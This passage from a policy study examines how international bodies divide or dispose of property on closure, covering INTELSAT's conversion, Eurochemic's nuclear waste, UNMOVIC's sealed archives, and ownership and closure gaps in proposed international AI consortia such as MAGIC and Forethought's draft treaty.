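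This was much more generous to departing members than CERN's treaty, which gives them nothing. INTELSAT also avoided the work that Umbricht's team had to do in East Africa, because the accounts already showed what everything had cost and who owned how much. But anything INTELSAT had obtained cheaply counted for very little. An investor that left before 2001 received almost nothing for a good orbital position, even though the position might be worth more than the satellite in it.

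Unlike the tin treaty, the operating agreement also specified who had to pay claims against the organization. If a tribunal ordered INTELSAT to pay a claim and its insurance did not cover the whole amount, the investors had to pay the rest in proportion to their shares, regardless of the limit on their capital contributions. They owed this money to INTELSAT, though, so an outside creditor might still have had trouble claiming it from them directly.

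### Inventions and technical data

Under the interim agreements, members had free access to all the programme's inventions and technical data. This access was one of the main attractions for European governments, which had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

The permanent rules gave more protection to the companies that built the satellites. A contractor normally kept ownership of what it invented. INTELSAT had the right to learn about the invention without paying and to share the information with its investors and others in member countries. They could use the invention free of charge for INTELSAT's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, such as a national satellite programme, they had to agree on fair terms with the owner. INTELSAT could not favour one investor over another.

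A contractor might also use its own older technology in the work. INTELSAT tried to secure rights to that technology too, on fair and reasonable terms, but only if the contractor was free to grant them and the new invention could not be used effectively without the older technology.

These rules left little to divide in 2001, because contractors owned most of the patents and the investors already had rights to use them. The free licence was worth most to investors while the common system was running. It covered information but not skill, so a country with no satellite industry could do little with a set of drawings.

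### Why the members converted it

By the 1990s INTELSAT had lost much of its original purpose. According to Forethought, national satellite systems began competing with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. INTELSAT had to charge every country the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, they also fell in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich members were less willing to support this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win friends.

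Private operators also complained that they had to compete with INTELSAT even though it paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. INTELSAT needed the agreement of a very large membership for decisions that a company could make quickly. In 1998 it tried a partial remedy by moving five of its satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies.

In March 2000, the US Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which threatened to restrict the services INTELSAT could sell in the United States unless it became an independent commercial company. The new company also had to sell stock to the public by about October 2001, so that the old investors would own a much smaller part of it. Many of these investors were national telephone companies, which might favour a satellite operator they owned and keep its rivals out of their home markets.

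### What moved in July 2001

The transfer took place on 18 July 2001.

| Item | Who received it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customer contracts and other operating assets | Intelsat | In return for public service duties |
| Debts and other liabilities | Intelsat | The company took over nearly all of them |
| Staff | Mostly Intelsat | A few remained with the treaty organization |
| Shares in the company | INTELSAT's investors | In proportion to their investment shares |
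| Orbital positions and frequencies | Intelsat, for use only | Under American and British licences |
| Supervision of the public service duties | ITSO | Money set aside for twelve years |

Each investor exchanged its share of INTELSAT for the same percentage of the company. The investors didn't have to agree on a price for the satellites, because a change in their value would affect every shareholder in proportion to its holding. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company that had bought COMSAT, was the largest shareholder, with about 24%.

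At first, the shareholders could not easily sell their shares. Telecommunications stocks had collapsed, Congress extended the deadline for the public offering, and Intelsat called off a planned sale in 2004. Congress then allowed the company to skip the offering if it reduced the old investors' ownership in some other way. Four private equity firms met that condition in January 2005 by buying the whole company for about $3 billion and taking on its debts.

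At that price, Lockheed Martin's 24% was worth about $720 million, and a stake of 0.05%, the old minimum, was worth about $1.5 million. Payouts depended on past use of the satellites, so most of the money went to countries that already had good telephone networks. Each payout went to whoever owned the investing company by then. American taxpayers received none of Lockheed Martin's share directly, although their government had founded INTELSAT and negotiated its treaty.

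### What the members could not simply sell

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be some distance apart, so good positions are scarce. Only a state can register a position and its frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The state then licenses a company to use them.

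ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* explains that INTELSAT's members had let its registrations take priority over their own national satellite systems. ITSO therefore calls the registrations the members' "Common Heritage". Since the conversion, the United States and Britain have held the registrations and licensed Intelsat to use them. The other members have a right to be heard but do not issue the licences.

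The members also wanted to protect countries that depended on INTELSAT. Many were poor or had few other connections with the outside world, and a company free to choose its customers might have dropped them. Intelsat therefore signed a Public Services Agreement with ITSO on the day of the transfer. ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018) reproduces it. The company has three duties:

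- It must keep at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Ocean regions, so that any country can connect with any other.
- It must honour special contracts with "lifeline" customers, the users in poor or thinly connected countries.
- It must give every country fair access to its system, on commercial terms.

Under the agreement, Intelsat accepts these duties in exchange for the assets. The duties are subject to national law, so if a law prevents Intelsat from serving a country, the company only has to make its best efforts to limit the harm. This could matter to Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which are ITSO members under American sanctions.

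### ITSO's powers

ITSO can demand reports from the company, review its performance and make recommendations. It can also advise lifeline customers and mediate their disputes, but it cannot bring claims for them. If talks with the company's managers and directors fail, ITSO can start binding arbitration.

The arbitrator can order the company to correct a breach and can issue further orders if it does not. However, the company has reasonable discretion over how to comply, and the arbitrator must avoid unduly limiting its "commercial flexibility". Damages cover only financial losses to ITSO or the company. If a poor country lost its satellite link, ITSO might lose no money, so the threat of damages is weak. The country could not sue under the agreement either, because only the two parties have rights under it. ITSO has no power to fine the company or take back the satellites.

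For its first twelve years, ITSO was funded by money that INTELSAT had set aside before the transfer. The members could have closed it after that, but in 2012 they decided to keep it. From then on, the agreement required the company to pay ITSO's costs, up to $1.8 million a year in 2013 dollars. ITSO and the company had to negotiate the amount, which gave the company a say in the budget of the organization that supervised it.

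The orbital positions needed separate protection because nothing in the original treaty ensured that the next user would accept the public service duties if Intelsat went bankrupt or stopped using a position. In March 2007 ITSO's members approved an amendment under which the United States and Britain may license these positions only to an operator that has signed a similar agreement with ITSO. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify the amendment, and it did not take effect until 16 January 2017. Four days earlier, the United States had asked the International Telecommunication Union to delete the registration at 177° East, over the Pacific. ITSO had already lost a neighbouring position at 178° East.

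The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acted much faster. In February 2008 it changed Intelsat's licences at ITSO's request. Since then, no other company has been able to replace Intelsat as licence holder for these frequencies unless it accepts the duties in the Public Services Agreement.

### Bankruptcy and the sale to SES

Funding agreements covered 2013 to 2019. Intelsat then refused to pay, and negotiations over 2020 and 2021 failed. ITSO began arbitration to get money and information about the company's network.

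By then Intelsat was in serious financial trouble. Its owners had borrowed heavily to buy the company and its rival PanAmSat. In May 2020 Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States with debts of about $15 billion, which suspended ITSO's arbitration. It left bankruptcy in February 2022 with about $7 billion of debt, and its former creditors owned most of the company. The satellites kept working throughout the bankruptcy, but ITSO depended on short-term payments and could not plan ahead.

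ITSO did not get the information it wanted either. According to its annual report, Intelsat provided so little in 2025 that ITSO could not judge whether the company had met its duties, which left ITSO doing little actual supervision. However, ITSO is fighting for its budget and has reason to stress its difficulties.

In April 2024 SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion in cash (SES, 2025). Intelsat reported that 99.99% of the votes at its shareholders' meeting were in favour. ITSO had no vote, but it told the FCC that the sale seemed likely to help Intelsat keep following its public service principles, and that the company had not given ITSO enough money in recent years (Warren Communications News, 2025).

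The FCC approved the sale on 11 July 2025 and confirmed that the public service duties and licence conditions still applied, according to ITSO's letter to its member states, *FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat* (2025). SES completed the purchase six days later. ITSO's new director general then negotiated a better funding agreement, which runs to the end of the 2028 fiscal year.

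ITSO still has 149 member states, which pay nothing to belong. Its brochure names three staff (ITSO, 2026). ITSO's *Tentative Working Agenda* (2026) for its Assembly of 30 September to 2 October 2026 lists possible changes to the agreement with SES, a model agreement for other operators, and a legal analysis of whether a company could use American bankruptcy law to escape the Public Services Agreement. ITSO's earlier *Tentative Agenda* (2025) listed the last item as an opinion on why a company could not do so.

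A bankrupt company can usually reject a contract if both sides still have important duties to perform, leaving the other side as one more creditor with a claim for damages. ITSO could argue that it performed its duties in 2001 by handing over the satellites. That argument might not help much, because a court that accepted it could treat the company's remaining duties as an old debt and reduce or cancel them. ITSO's agreement survived the last bankruptcy, but its members evidently do not consider the matter settled.

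### Was it a good bargain?

Converting Intelsat into a company was a good way to handle its property. Customers kept their service, and the members never had to divide a satellite fleet that was worth much more as a single network. Unlike the Tin Council's creditors, Intelsat's creditors still had a debtor with assets and income. Investors received shares that they could eventually sell at a market price. This was probably fairer than the old formula, because buyers would also pay for the customers and the use of the orbital positions.

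The public duties fared less well, though they have outlasted several changes of owner and a bankruptcy. There is no clear evidence that a country lost its connection because the company broke its promises, but competition from cables and newer satellites may explain that just as well as ITSO's supervision does. The supervision worked best while ITSO had its own money and became much weaker once ITSO depended on the company for funding.

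More money at the start would have solved much of this problem. At a return of 4% after inflation, a fund of $45 million, only 1.5% of what the investors received for the company in 2005, would have paid ITSO $1.8 million a year indefinitely. With that income, ITSO would not have had to negotiate with the company it was supposed to supervise.

A fund would not have given ITSO more power over the company. The FCC's licence condition probably protects the public duties more than the contract does, since a buyer that refuses those duties cannot use the frequencies. But this protection depends on the American government, which can change its licensing policy and has already given up one of the orbital positions it held for everyone.

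## Dangerous plant and dangerous files: Eurochemic and the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

INTELSAT's investors all wanted a share of what it owned, but some organizations also leave property that is dangerous or expensive to keep, and the members have to decide who must take it. Eurochemic, a company that European states created to process used nuclear fuel, left a contaminated plant and radioactive waste in Belgium. The UN's weapons inspectors for Iraq left files that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

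### Why Eurochemic stopped

Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating it into uranium, plutonium and waste. The uranium and plutonium can be reused in reactors, but the plutonium can also be used to make bombs.

In December 1957, thirteen governments signed the convention founding Eurochemic, which was to build a joint reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium. The convention took effect on 27 July 1959. Eurochemic was a joint undertaking of what is now the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD. Its shareholders were governments, public institutions and firms from the member countries, according to its *Activity Report 1981* (1982).

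Belgium had asked for the plant. It had gained privileged access to American nuclear knowledge by selling the United States uranium from the Congo, then a Belgian colony, and wanted to keep its lead, according to the *Eurochemic brochure* on eurochemic.be, a website about the plant's history.

The plant opened in 1966. Its founders hoped it would become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) explains that it was too small and had to compete with its members' national projects. It could treat at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, and France and West Germany were turning to larger plants of their own, according to eurochemic.be. In eight years it processed about 220 tons of fuel, less than half its capacity on average. The board decided in November 1971 to stop, and the plant closed at the end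 of 1974.

The company could not close with the plant, because it had a legal duty to treat the waste and store it for the time being. Its founders had given it a life of fifteen years, which would have ended in July 1974 if they counted from the convention's entry into force. The members extended this to July 1979 so that the waste programme could go ahead, according to a company report held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. The company was still treating waste in 1981. Eurochemic had no successor ready to take over its waste in 1974, whereas the Coal and Steel Community could expire on its planned date because another body was ready to manage its remaining loans.

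### What remained at Mol

The main building held 106 cells and 1,500 tonnes of metal components, according to *Know-how and Experience of the Decommissioning of the Eurochemic Reprocessing Plant* (Walthéry, Mast and colleagues, 2024). Staff first decontaminated the plant until people could enter every cell where the chemical work had taken place. This added to the waste the plant had produced while it was running.

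*Reprocessing, decontamination and decommissioning waste management at Eurochemic* (1982) describes the separate treatment that each kind of waste needed. The company mixed medium-level liquid waste with bitumen and planned to turn the most radioactive liquids into glass. It destroyed used solvent and prepared to dissolve plutonium-contaminated solids in acid. It was also building a unit to recover the plutonium, which was both valuable and dangerous, from those solids.

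Eurochemic's report for 1981 lists 1,414.4 cubic metres of waste mixed into bitumen and 7,908 drums in storage. That December, a chemical reaction during this treatment burned the contents of four drums as staff were filling them, but the consequences were limited.

### Who took the site and who paid

An agreement between Eurochemic and the Belgian government took effect on 30 October 1978. It provided for a Belgian company or public body to take over the site and fixed Eurochemic's obligations to Belgium. The Belgian government was considering restarting the plant to process the country's own fuel, so the site was a potential asset as well as a hazard.

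For ten years, while the plant's future was undecided, more than 190 employees maintained it for a possible restart. That is about 1,900 person-years of work on a plant that never reopened. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, because a contaminated plant needs constant supervision.

In 1984 the government transferred the site to Belgoprocess, a new subsidiary of the company that managed fuel for Belgian nuclear power stations. Belgoprocess' *History milestones* recounts that two years later the government gave up reprocessing and moved Belgoprocess to NIRAS, the national agency for radioactive waste. Belgium might have bargained harder in 1978 if it had known that the plant would be only a liability by then.

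The other members did help pay for the decommissioning. According to eurochemic.be's *A Second Life*, the thirteen countries put together a budget that allowed the Belgian government to finance it. They also kept working together on the waste, through the company, for about ten years after reprocessing ended. The company's history ends in 1990, sixteen years after the plant closed, and dismantling continued long after that. The Nuclear Energy Agency sees this as proof that the governments were determined to take responsibility for the site. The agency sponsored the project and so has reason to judge them generously, but the governments did treat the waste as a shared problem. The Tin Council's members, by contrast, spent four years denying responsibility for its debts.

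One likely reason is that Eurochemic's shareholders owed this debt to a fellow shareholder, Belgium. Belgium could raise the debt in every other negotiation on nuclear energy, whereas a London metal broker had no such influence over the Indonesian government. The waste also came from fuel that the members had sent.

The members could instead have divided the waste, with each country taking back an amount in proportion to the fuel it had delivered. That is the closest equivalent to the pro rata rule for something nobody wants. But each country would then have had to ship its treated waste home and store it safely. One store at Mol was almost certainly cheaper and safer, provided that the others compensated Belgium.

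How the other members compensated Belgium matters a great deal, because nobody had decommissioned a reprocessing plant before and any estimate was uncertain. A fixed sum ends the other members' obligations but leaves the host state to pay for any overrun. Suppose the members had expected the work to cost $100 million, with Belgium contributing 15%, but it then cost $160 million. If the budget was fixed, Belgium would pay its $15 million plus the extra $60 million, or 47% of the total. If the members had agreed to share the actual cost in the same proportions, Belgium would pay $24 million.

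Belgium's later cleanup costs suggest that this risk was real. Cleaning up the country's old nuclear sites, including Eurochemic's, will cost at least €3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian nuclear waste sites will cost at least € 3 billion*. Electricity consumers paid €550 million towards it between 2003 and 2013, and their contribution was due to rise to as much as €69 million a year. Belgians were still paying more than a decade after the international company had gone, though these figures cover several sites and do not give Eurochemic's share.

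In return, Belgium's workers learned to decommission a reprocessing plant before anyone else had done so, and Belgoprocess went on to process radioactive waste for the whole country.

### Leaving before the bill arrives

The Netherlands withdrew from Eurochemic in 1975 and Turkey in 1980, which left eleven member countries. The website's account of the budget still gives the number as thirteen. That figure may be the number of founders, or the two governments may have paid their share after leaving.

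The difference matters when drafting a closure clause. Under CERN's convention, only states that are members on the day of dissolution share a surplus or bear a deficit. That is reasonable for an organization with money in the bank, because a state that leaves early gives up its share. If the organization will leave a hazard behind, the same rule rewards states for leaving early and puts the whole bill on those that stay. A better rule would make each state liable for the waste produced while it was a member, even if it later withdrew.

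### What the members learned

The members didn't need to divide the technical knowledge in the 1970s, because they had been sharing it since the start. Eurochemic ran a large research programme and trained many specialists from the member countries. The training may have been its greatest success. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) highlights it, but acknowledges that the company failed to promote a joint industrial policy.

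The success probably contributed to the failure. Governments that had helped pay for the research and sent people to Mol to learn from it were better able to build national plants, which then took the business that Eurochemic needed. A joint project can hardly avoid this if it promises members full access to its technology and leaves them free to compete with the project.

The same knowledge can be used to make weapons. In May 1974, a few months before the plant at Mol closed, India tested a bomb made with plutonium it had separated from reactor fuel. India had never belonged to Eurochemic, but the test showed that a civilian reprocessing programme could produce material for a bomb.

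By 1981 an essay in *International Organization*, which Disarmament Diplomacy later reprinted, had examined past multinational nuclear bodies for ways to deal with the proliferation problem raised by Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects states' right to peaceful nuclear technology. In one view, an international plant reduces the danger because states that share it have less need to build their own and can watch each other. Others worry that it teaches a sensitive skill to states that might not otherwise have acquired it.

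Eurochemic gives some support to both sides. Of its thirteen members, only France has built nuclear weapons, and it tested its first in 1960, before the plant opened. But the plant did not stop members from starting national programmes, and it made reprocessing easier for them. The founders relied on the character of the thirteen states and had no way to take the knowledge back if one of those states changed its mind about weapons.

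### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

The UN Security Council's inspectors in Iraq collected knowledge that nobody wanted to share. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

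UNSCOM and its successor, UNMOVIC, were parts of the UN rather than separate international organizations. The UN therefore owned whatever they held, and the Security Council could close them by a vote without waiting for states to ratify anything. The resolution that created UNMOVIC also gave it all of UNSCOM's assets, liabilities and archives. This was simpler than most successions, and it spared creditors a split in which one body took the property and another took the debts. But some of what UNMOVIC received had never been properly listed.

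The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and never went back. UNMOVIC continued for more than four years with almost nothing to do. *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, lists the disagreements that delayed UNMOVIC's closure. Some Council members did not want to end international oversight before Iraq had a legitimate government. Britain and the United States wanted the closing resolution to cite the findings of the American-led weapons search. Russia doubted those findings because UNMOVIC had not seen the evidence, and wanted a final report from UNMOVIC. Members also disagreed about whether to keep the inspectors' expertise, for example through a list of people the UN could call on.

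The Council finally ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007, in resolution 1762. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained (United Nations, 2007). The Council asked the Secretary-General to dispose of the archives and other property, to keep sensitive information "under strict control", and to report within three months.

Two days earlier, UNMOVIC had published a long history of Iraq's weapons programmes on its website. It had removed technical material that might help someone to develop weapons, and confidential information such as the names of people, companies and countries (UN Security Council, 2007). UNMOVIC planned to classify its archive on the same two principles. The public therefore got an official account of what the inspectors had found, which made it easier to justify sealing the files it was based on.

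### The packages in the office

UNMOVIC had about 1,400 linear feet of files in New York, according to its spokesperson in *Iraq Chemical Agent Is Found in U.N. Office* (The New York Sun). On 24 August 2007 an employee packing the files found two small plastic packages containing vials and tubes of unknown liquids.

The staff sealed the packages, locked them in a safe and tested the air, which was clean. The following week they found an inspection report showing that UNSCOM had brought the items from a former Iraqi chemical weapons site in 1996. The inventory suggested that one package might contain phosgene, a poisonous gas used in the First World War, according to UN News' *UN weapons inspectors say archived vials from Iraq pose no immediate threat*. The other held standards for calibrating laboratory equipment. Inspectors were supposed to send such items straight to a laboratory, and UNMOVIC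 could not explain how these had reached an office near the UN headquarters.

American authorities took the packages away for testing. In September the UN appointed a panel to find out what had happened. Officials thought the suspected phosgene was actually a commercial solvent, and the panel confirmed that it was "non-hazardous", as The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel* reported.

The alarm was false, but for eleven years two successive commissions had kept a possible chemical weapon sample in an office without knowing it. UNMOVIC could have found it in 1999 if someone had checked UNSCOM's property against the inspection reports before accepting it. The discovery was also awkward for the Secretary-General, who was about to tell the Council how the UN would keep the archive safe. Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) predicted that members would therefore give his plan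 serious attention.

### Rules for a sealed archive

The spokesperson told Arms Control Today in July 2007 that most of the documents in the archive were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information. Only fourteen employees remained to sort them, about one for every hundred feet of files. Separating the safe passages from the dangerous ones would have taken many years, so it was more practical to seal most of the archive and decide later what to release.

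The Secretary-General asked the UN Security Council how long the seal should last and whether anyone should have access sooner. The Council replied in its *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), which also covers the equipment and the money.

| Property | Where it went | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential files | UN archives | Closed for 30 years |
| Strictly confidential files | UN archives | Closed for 60 years |
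| Equipment that was not sensitive | Iraqi government | Quick and cheap transfer |
| Equipment that was sensitive or under export controls | No fixed recipient | Disposal after consulting the seller or donor |
| Money not needed for the closure | Development Fund for Iraq | $25.1 million already paid by November 2007 |
| Money kept for the closure | UN | $12 million, with anything unspent going to the fund |

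The two periods, counted from the date of the letter, end in 2037 and 2067, but the files do not become public then. The Secretary-General must review them every five years and consult any state that supplied information in confidence. He may then recommend release, which takes effect only if no member of the Council objects, so a single member can keep a file closed indefinitely. Ordinary UN records are easier to release. Under rules that the United Nations (2007) issued the same year, officials review classified records for possible release before the records reach the archives.

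States and relevant international organizations can ask for access earlier. The Council gave the IAEA, the UN Environment Programme and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as examples. It wanted a three-person committee, nominated by the Secretary-General and approved by the Council, to consider the reasons for each request and make a recommendation. Again, any Council member could block access.

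The Secretary-General set this up slightly differently, telling the Council in June 2008 that the committee would be permanent and would consist of one senior official each from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments. A permanent committee can gain experience and treat similar requests alike. But all three members work for the Secretary-General, so the Council's right to object is the only outside check on them.

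The archive also holds the names of companies that had supplied Iraq. Dawn reported that the chief inspector, Hans Blix, refused to publish such names during the inspections because the companies were useful sources and might stop cooperating. UNMOVIC no longer needed sources once it closed, but future inspectors would, and companies are unlikely to help them if the UN publishes what companies told earlier inspectors.

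UNMOVIC closed on 29 February 2008, eight months after the Council's vote. Three support staff stayed for another three months. By June the UN had finished arranging the archive and strengthened security around the building, but it was still creating a secure storage area inside. The Secretary-General did not provide the monthly progress reports the Council had asked for.

### Equipment and money

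The UN gave some of the ordinary equipment to the Iraqi government. The rule for sensitive equipment was more unusual, because it gave whoever had sold or donated an item a say in what happened to it. This helped the UN comply with export controls, since a state that had allowed a sale to UN inspectors had not necessarily agreed to let Iraq have the same machine.

The Council sent the surplus to Iraq rather than to the UN's members because Iraqi oil revenue had funded UNMOVIC. This was consistent with the pro rata rule, although Iraq had never had any choice about the inspections. The $12 million held back was almost a third of the $37.1 million available. Without it, the archivists would have had to ask member states for money to protect the newly sealed files.

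The Council wanted any unspent part of the $12 million to go to Iraq as soon as the closure was complete, so it left no fund to guard the archive until 2067. The cost presumably falls on the UN's ordinary budget, which is acceptable as long as the UN is solvent and still cares about the files. Storing paper costs far less than storing nuclear waste, but the custodian of either will still be paying after most governments have long forgotten the matter.

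### Why the files stayed in one place

Once Belgium took the waste at Mol, the other members were rid of the danger and owed Belgium only money. The inspectors' files, unlike the waste, could be copied, so giving each member a copy would have multiplied the danger and broken promises to the states that had provided intelligence in confidence. It was therefore best to give the files to a single recipient, and the UN was a better choice than any government because it had no weapons programme that could use the information.

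The Council could have destroyed the files instead of sealing them, an option Belgium did not have with its waste. That would have ended the risk of theft and the cost of storage. But Russia and others still disputed what had happened to Iraq's weapons, and inspectors elsewhere might need the records to recognize a supplier or trace old stocks. The provision for early access suggests that the Council took such uses seriously. Sealing the files keeps those uses possible, but the files' security will depend for decades on locks, guards and the good sense of future officials.

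Former inspectors still knew much of what was in the sealed files, and the states that had supplied intelligence presumably kept their own copies. In his final report, the Secretary-General suggested finding practical ways to preserve UNMOVIC's expertise, a question that had divided the Council for years. The UN ended up with detailed rules for the files but no comparable plan for preserving that expertise.

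## What proposals for an AI consortium say about ownership and closure

The UN could decide what to do with the inspectors' files because it clearly owned them. Ownership would be less clear in an AI consortium, an organization through which several states would jointly develop the most advanced AI, possibly as the only body allowed to do so. No such consortium exists as of December 2026.

The nearest thing to an AI consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The participating countries also plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, about what 11,400 chips running nonstop would provide. The lab should start work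 in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI will work alongside Europe's AI companies rather than replace them. Closing it would probably be fairly simple, because it is supposed to practise open science and use public computers that other bodies run. A separate initiative, less like a consortium, began in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). An oversight body would not develop models, so it would leave much less behind if it closed.

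### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a far more powerful organization in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most or all kinds of work. MAGIC alone would be allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computing power, and its members would ban such training everywhere else. It would work in one highly secure facility and build more capable systems only after showing that the existing ones were safe. If it could not show this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

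Members of MAGIC would share its benefits "equitably". MAGIC could give a scientific discovery to every member at almost no cost, but profits are harder to share. The proposal has no formula for dividing them, no named owner for the models, and no procedure for closing the organization. It deliberately leaves the detailed legal rules for later work.

A long halt is probably the most likely way for MAGIC to end. Its members would be paying for an idle facility, as Belgium did for years at Mol, and some would eventually want their money back. They would also know less about what they owned than Eurochemic's members did, because MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

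Closing MAGIC could also end the ban on training elsewhere, if the same treaty established both. Former members would then be free to compete with each other while dividing the world's most advanced models. The founders could reduce this danger by putting the ban in a separate treaty that would outlast the organization.

### Forethought's draft treaty

The most detailed design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research group Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress. It includes a plain-English draft treaty, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model.

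The draft treats the organization much like a company and divides its equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Pays for it | Has votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | No | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has stayed outside the project but has not attacked its members or trained very large models without permission. These countries would split half of their 10% equally and half by population. The equity for later buyers would go on sale in stages to pay for successive training runs.

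The organization would hire one or more private companies to develop the AI, but it would own the resulting models and all other intellectual property from its work. Forethought based the plan on INTELSAT, but INTELSAT's contractors usually kept their inventions, so Forethought's organization would have much more technology to divide.

However, it might not be able to use all of it. A company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind would bring years of its own technology to the project, and the draft has no rule for that technology. INTELSAT tried to secure rights to technology of this kind. Without such rights, the members of an AI project that closed could own a model that they could not legally run or improve without the company's consent.

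The draft also has no closure clause. It describes its terms as interim and requires "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when the project had developed AGI.

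The draft has no rule like INTELSAT's for buying out investors whose states did not join its permanent treaty. If the members missed the deadline, they could disagree about whether the organization still existed, and therefore about whether anyone owned the models.

### What the voting rules would allow

Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes, which the United States would always have. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), passing intellectual property to private companies and amending the treaty.

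Whether the United States could reach two-thirds alone depends on who buys the last 23% of the equity, because companies would get no votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Total | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, because countries buy the whole 23% | 100% | 52.0% |
| All but the 23%, because companies buy it | 77% | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67% | 77.6% |

In the first case, the United States and all the other founders would hold 67% together, barely enough for a major decision. In the other two, the United States could amend the treaty by itself, so it could add a closure clause that suited it and then use it. The same would be true early on, before anyone had bought the last 23%, unless unsold equity counted towards the total.

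Forethought probably did not intend this. Its summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision, so the United States would need the support of at least five others. The draft treaty leaves out that condition. Restoring it would protect the smaller founders more than any change in their shares would.

Even then, members could dispose of much of the property without a major decision. The list of major decisions does not include dissolution or the sale of chips or data centres. It covers transfers of intellectual property to private companies but not to governments. On a literal reading, the United States could use its ordinary majority to transfer the models to its own government, leaving an organization that still existed but owned very little. Other members could reply that the list only gives examples and that such a transfer is obviously major,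 but the draft provides no court or arbitrator to decide the dispute.

The other founders could not force a division of the property if the United States objected, because even with every other country's support they would have at most 48% of the votes. A plan to split the encryption of the weights among the founders would give them some practical protection, but no right to any of the property.

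### Dividing the money

The draft gives investors profits in proportion to their investment but has no rule for dividing what remains at closure. There are at least two reasonable ways to divide it. Suppose $90 billion is left after debts and every investor paid the same price for its equity.

| Holder | By equity | By contributions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $46.8 billion | $52 billion |
| Other founders | $13.5 billion | $15 billion |
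| Countries in good standing | $9 billion | Nothing |
| Later buyers | $20.7 billion | $23 billion |

The usual pro rata rule for international organizations supports the second method, because the rule is based on what members have paid. But countries in good standing would have accepted limits on their own AI development in return for their equity. Treating those limits as worthless would be unfair and would gain the members $9 billion. The members could get the same result by declaring before the closure that some of these countries were no longer in good standing, which is another major decision. A closure clause should therefore fix the list of recipients at an earlier date.

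Later buyers could have a different complaint, because they would have paid more than the founders for the same share if equity became more expensive as the project succeeded. Dividing the 90 billion dollars in proportion to contributions would then give them more than 23 billion and leave less for the founders.

### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies that would hand over much of its property while still operating. The partnership would buy the newest chips and use them to train a model. It could then sell or transfer the chips to licensed companies or public agencies in the participating states and move on to the next generation. It could also give these licensed bodies the model's weights, so they could adapt the model and offer it to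 users in their own countries.

Belfield expects a decision on each new generation of chips every one or two years. If the partnership disposed of the old chips each time, a closure would leave only the latest generation to divide. Members would also have some experience of pricing and allocating chips, whereas East Africa's governments had no such experience with their railway wagons.

The proposal is less reassuring for an ally that wants to leave. Belfield thinks the United States would probably make the decisions, while allies could object, and withdraw if they were unhappy. The partnership's main computers would be on American soil, so an ally that withdrew would leave its investment behind. Belfield doesn't say how to calculate a refund. The ally's strongest claim would probably be to the equipment and models that its own licensed bodies had already received.

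Those bodies would need supervision to stop them from copying the models or training them to do dangerous things. Belfield suggests giving this task to a separate international AI agency. If the partnership closed, the agency could continue its inspections without needing a new employer for the inspectors or a new legal basis for their work.

### A company with shareholders

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AI development to one or more companies in which people and governments around the world could buy shares. One reason is that existing property law may be more reliable than rules that governments invent for AI. If such a company closed, company law would normally require it to pay its creditors first and then its shareholders. Courts already know how to apply this procedure, so nobody would have to design a new one.

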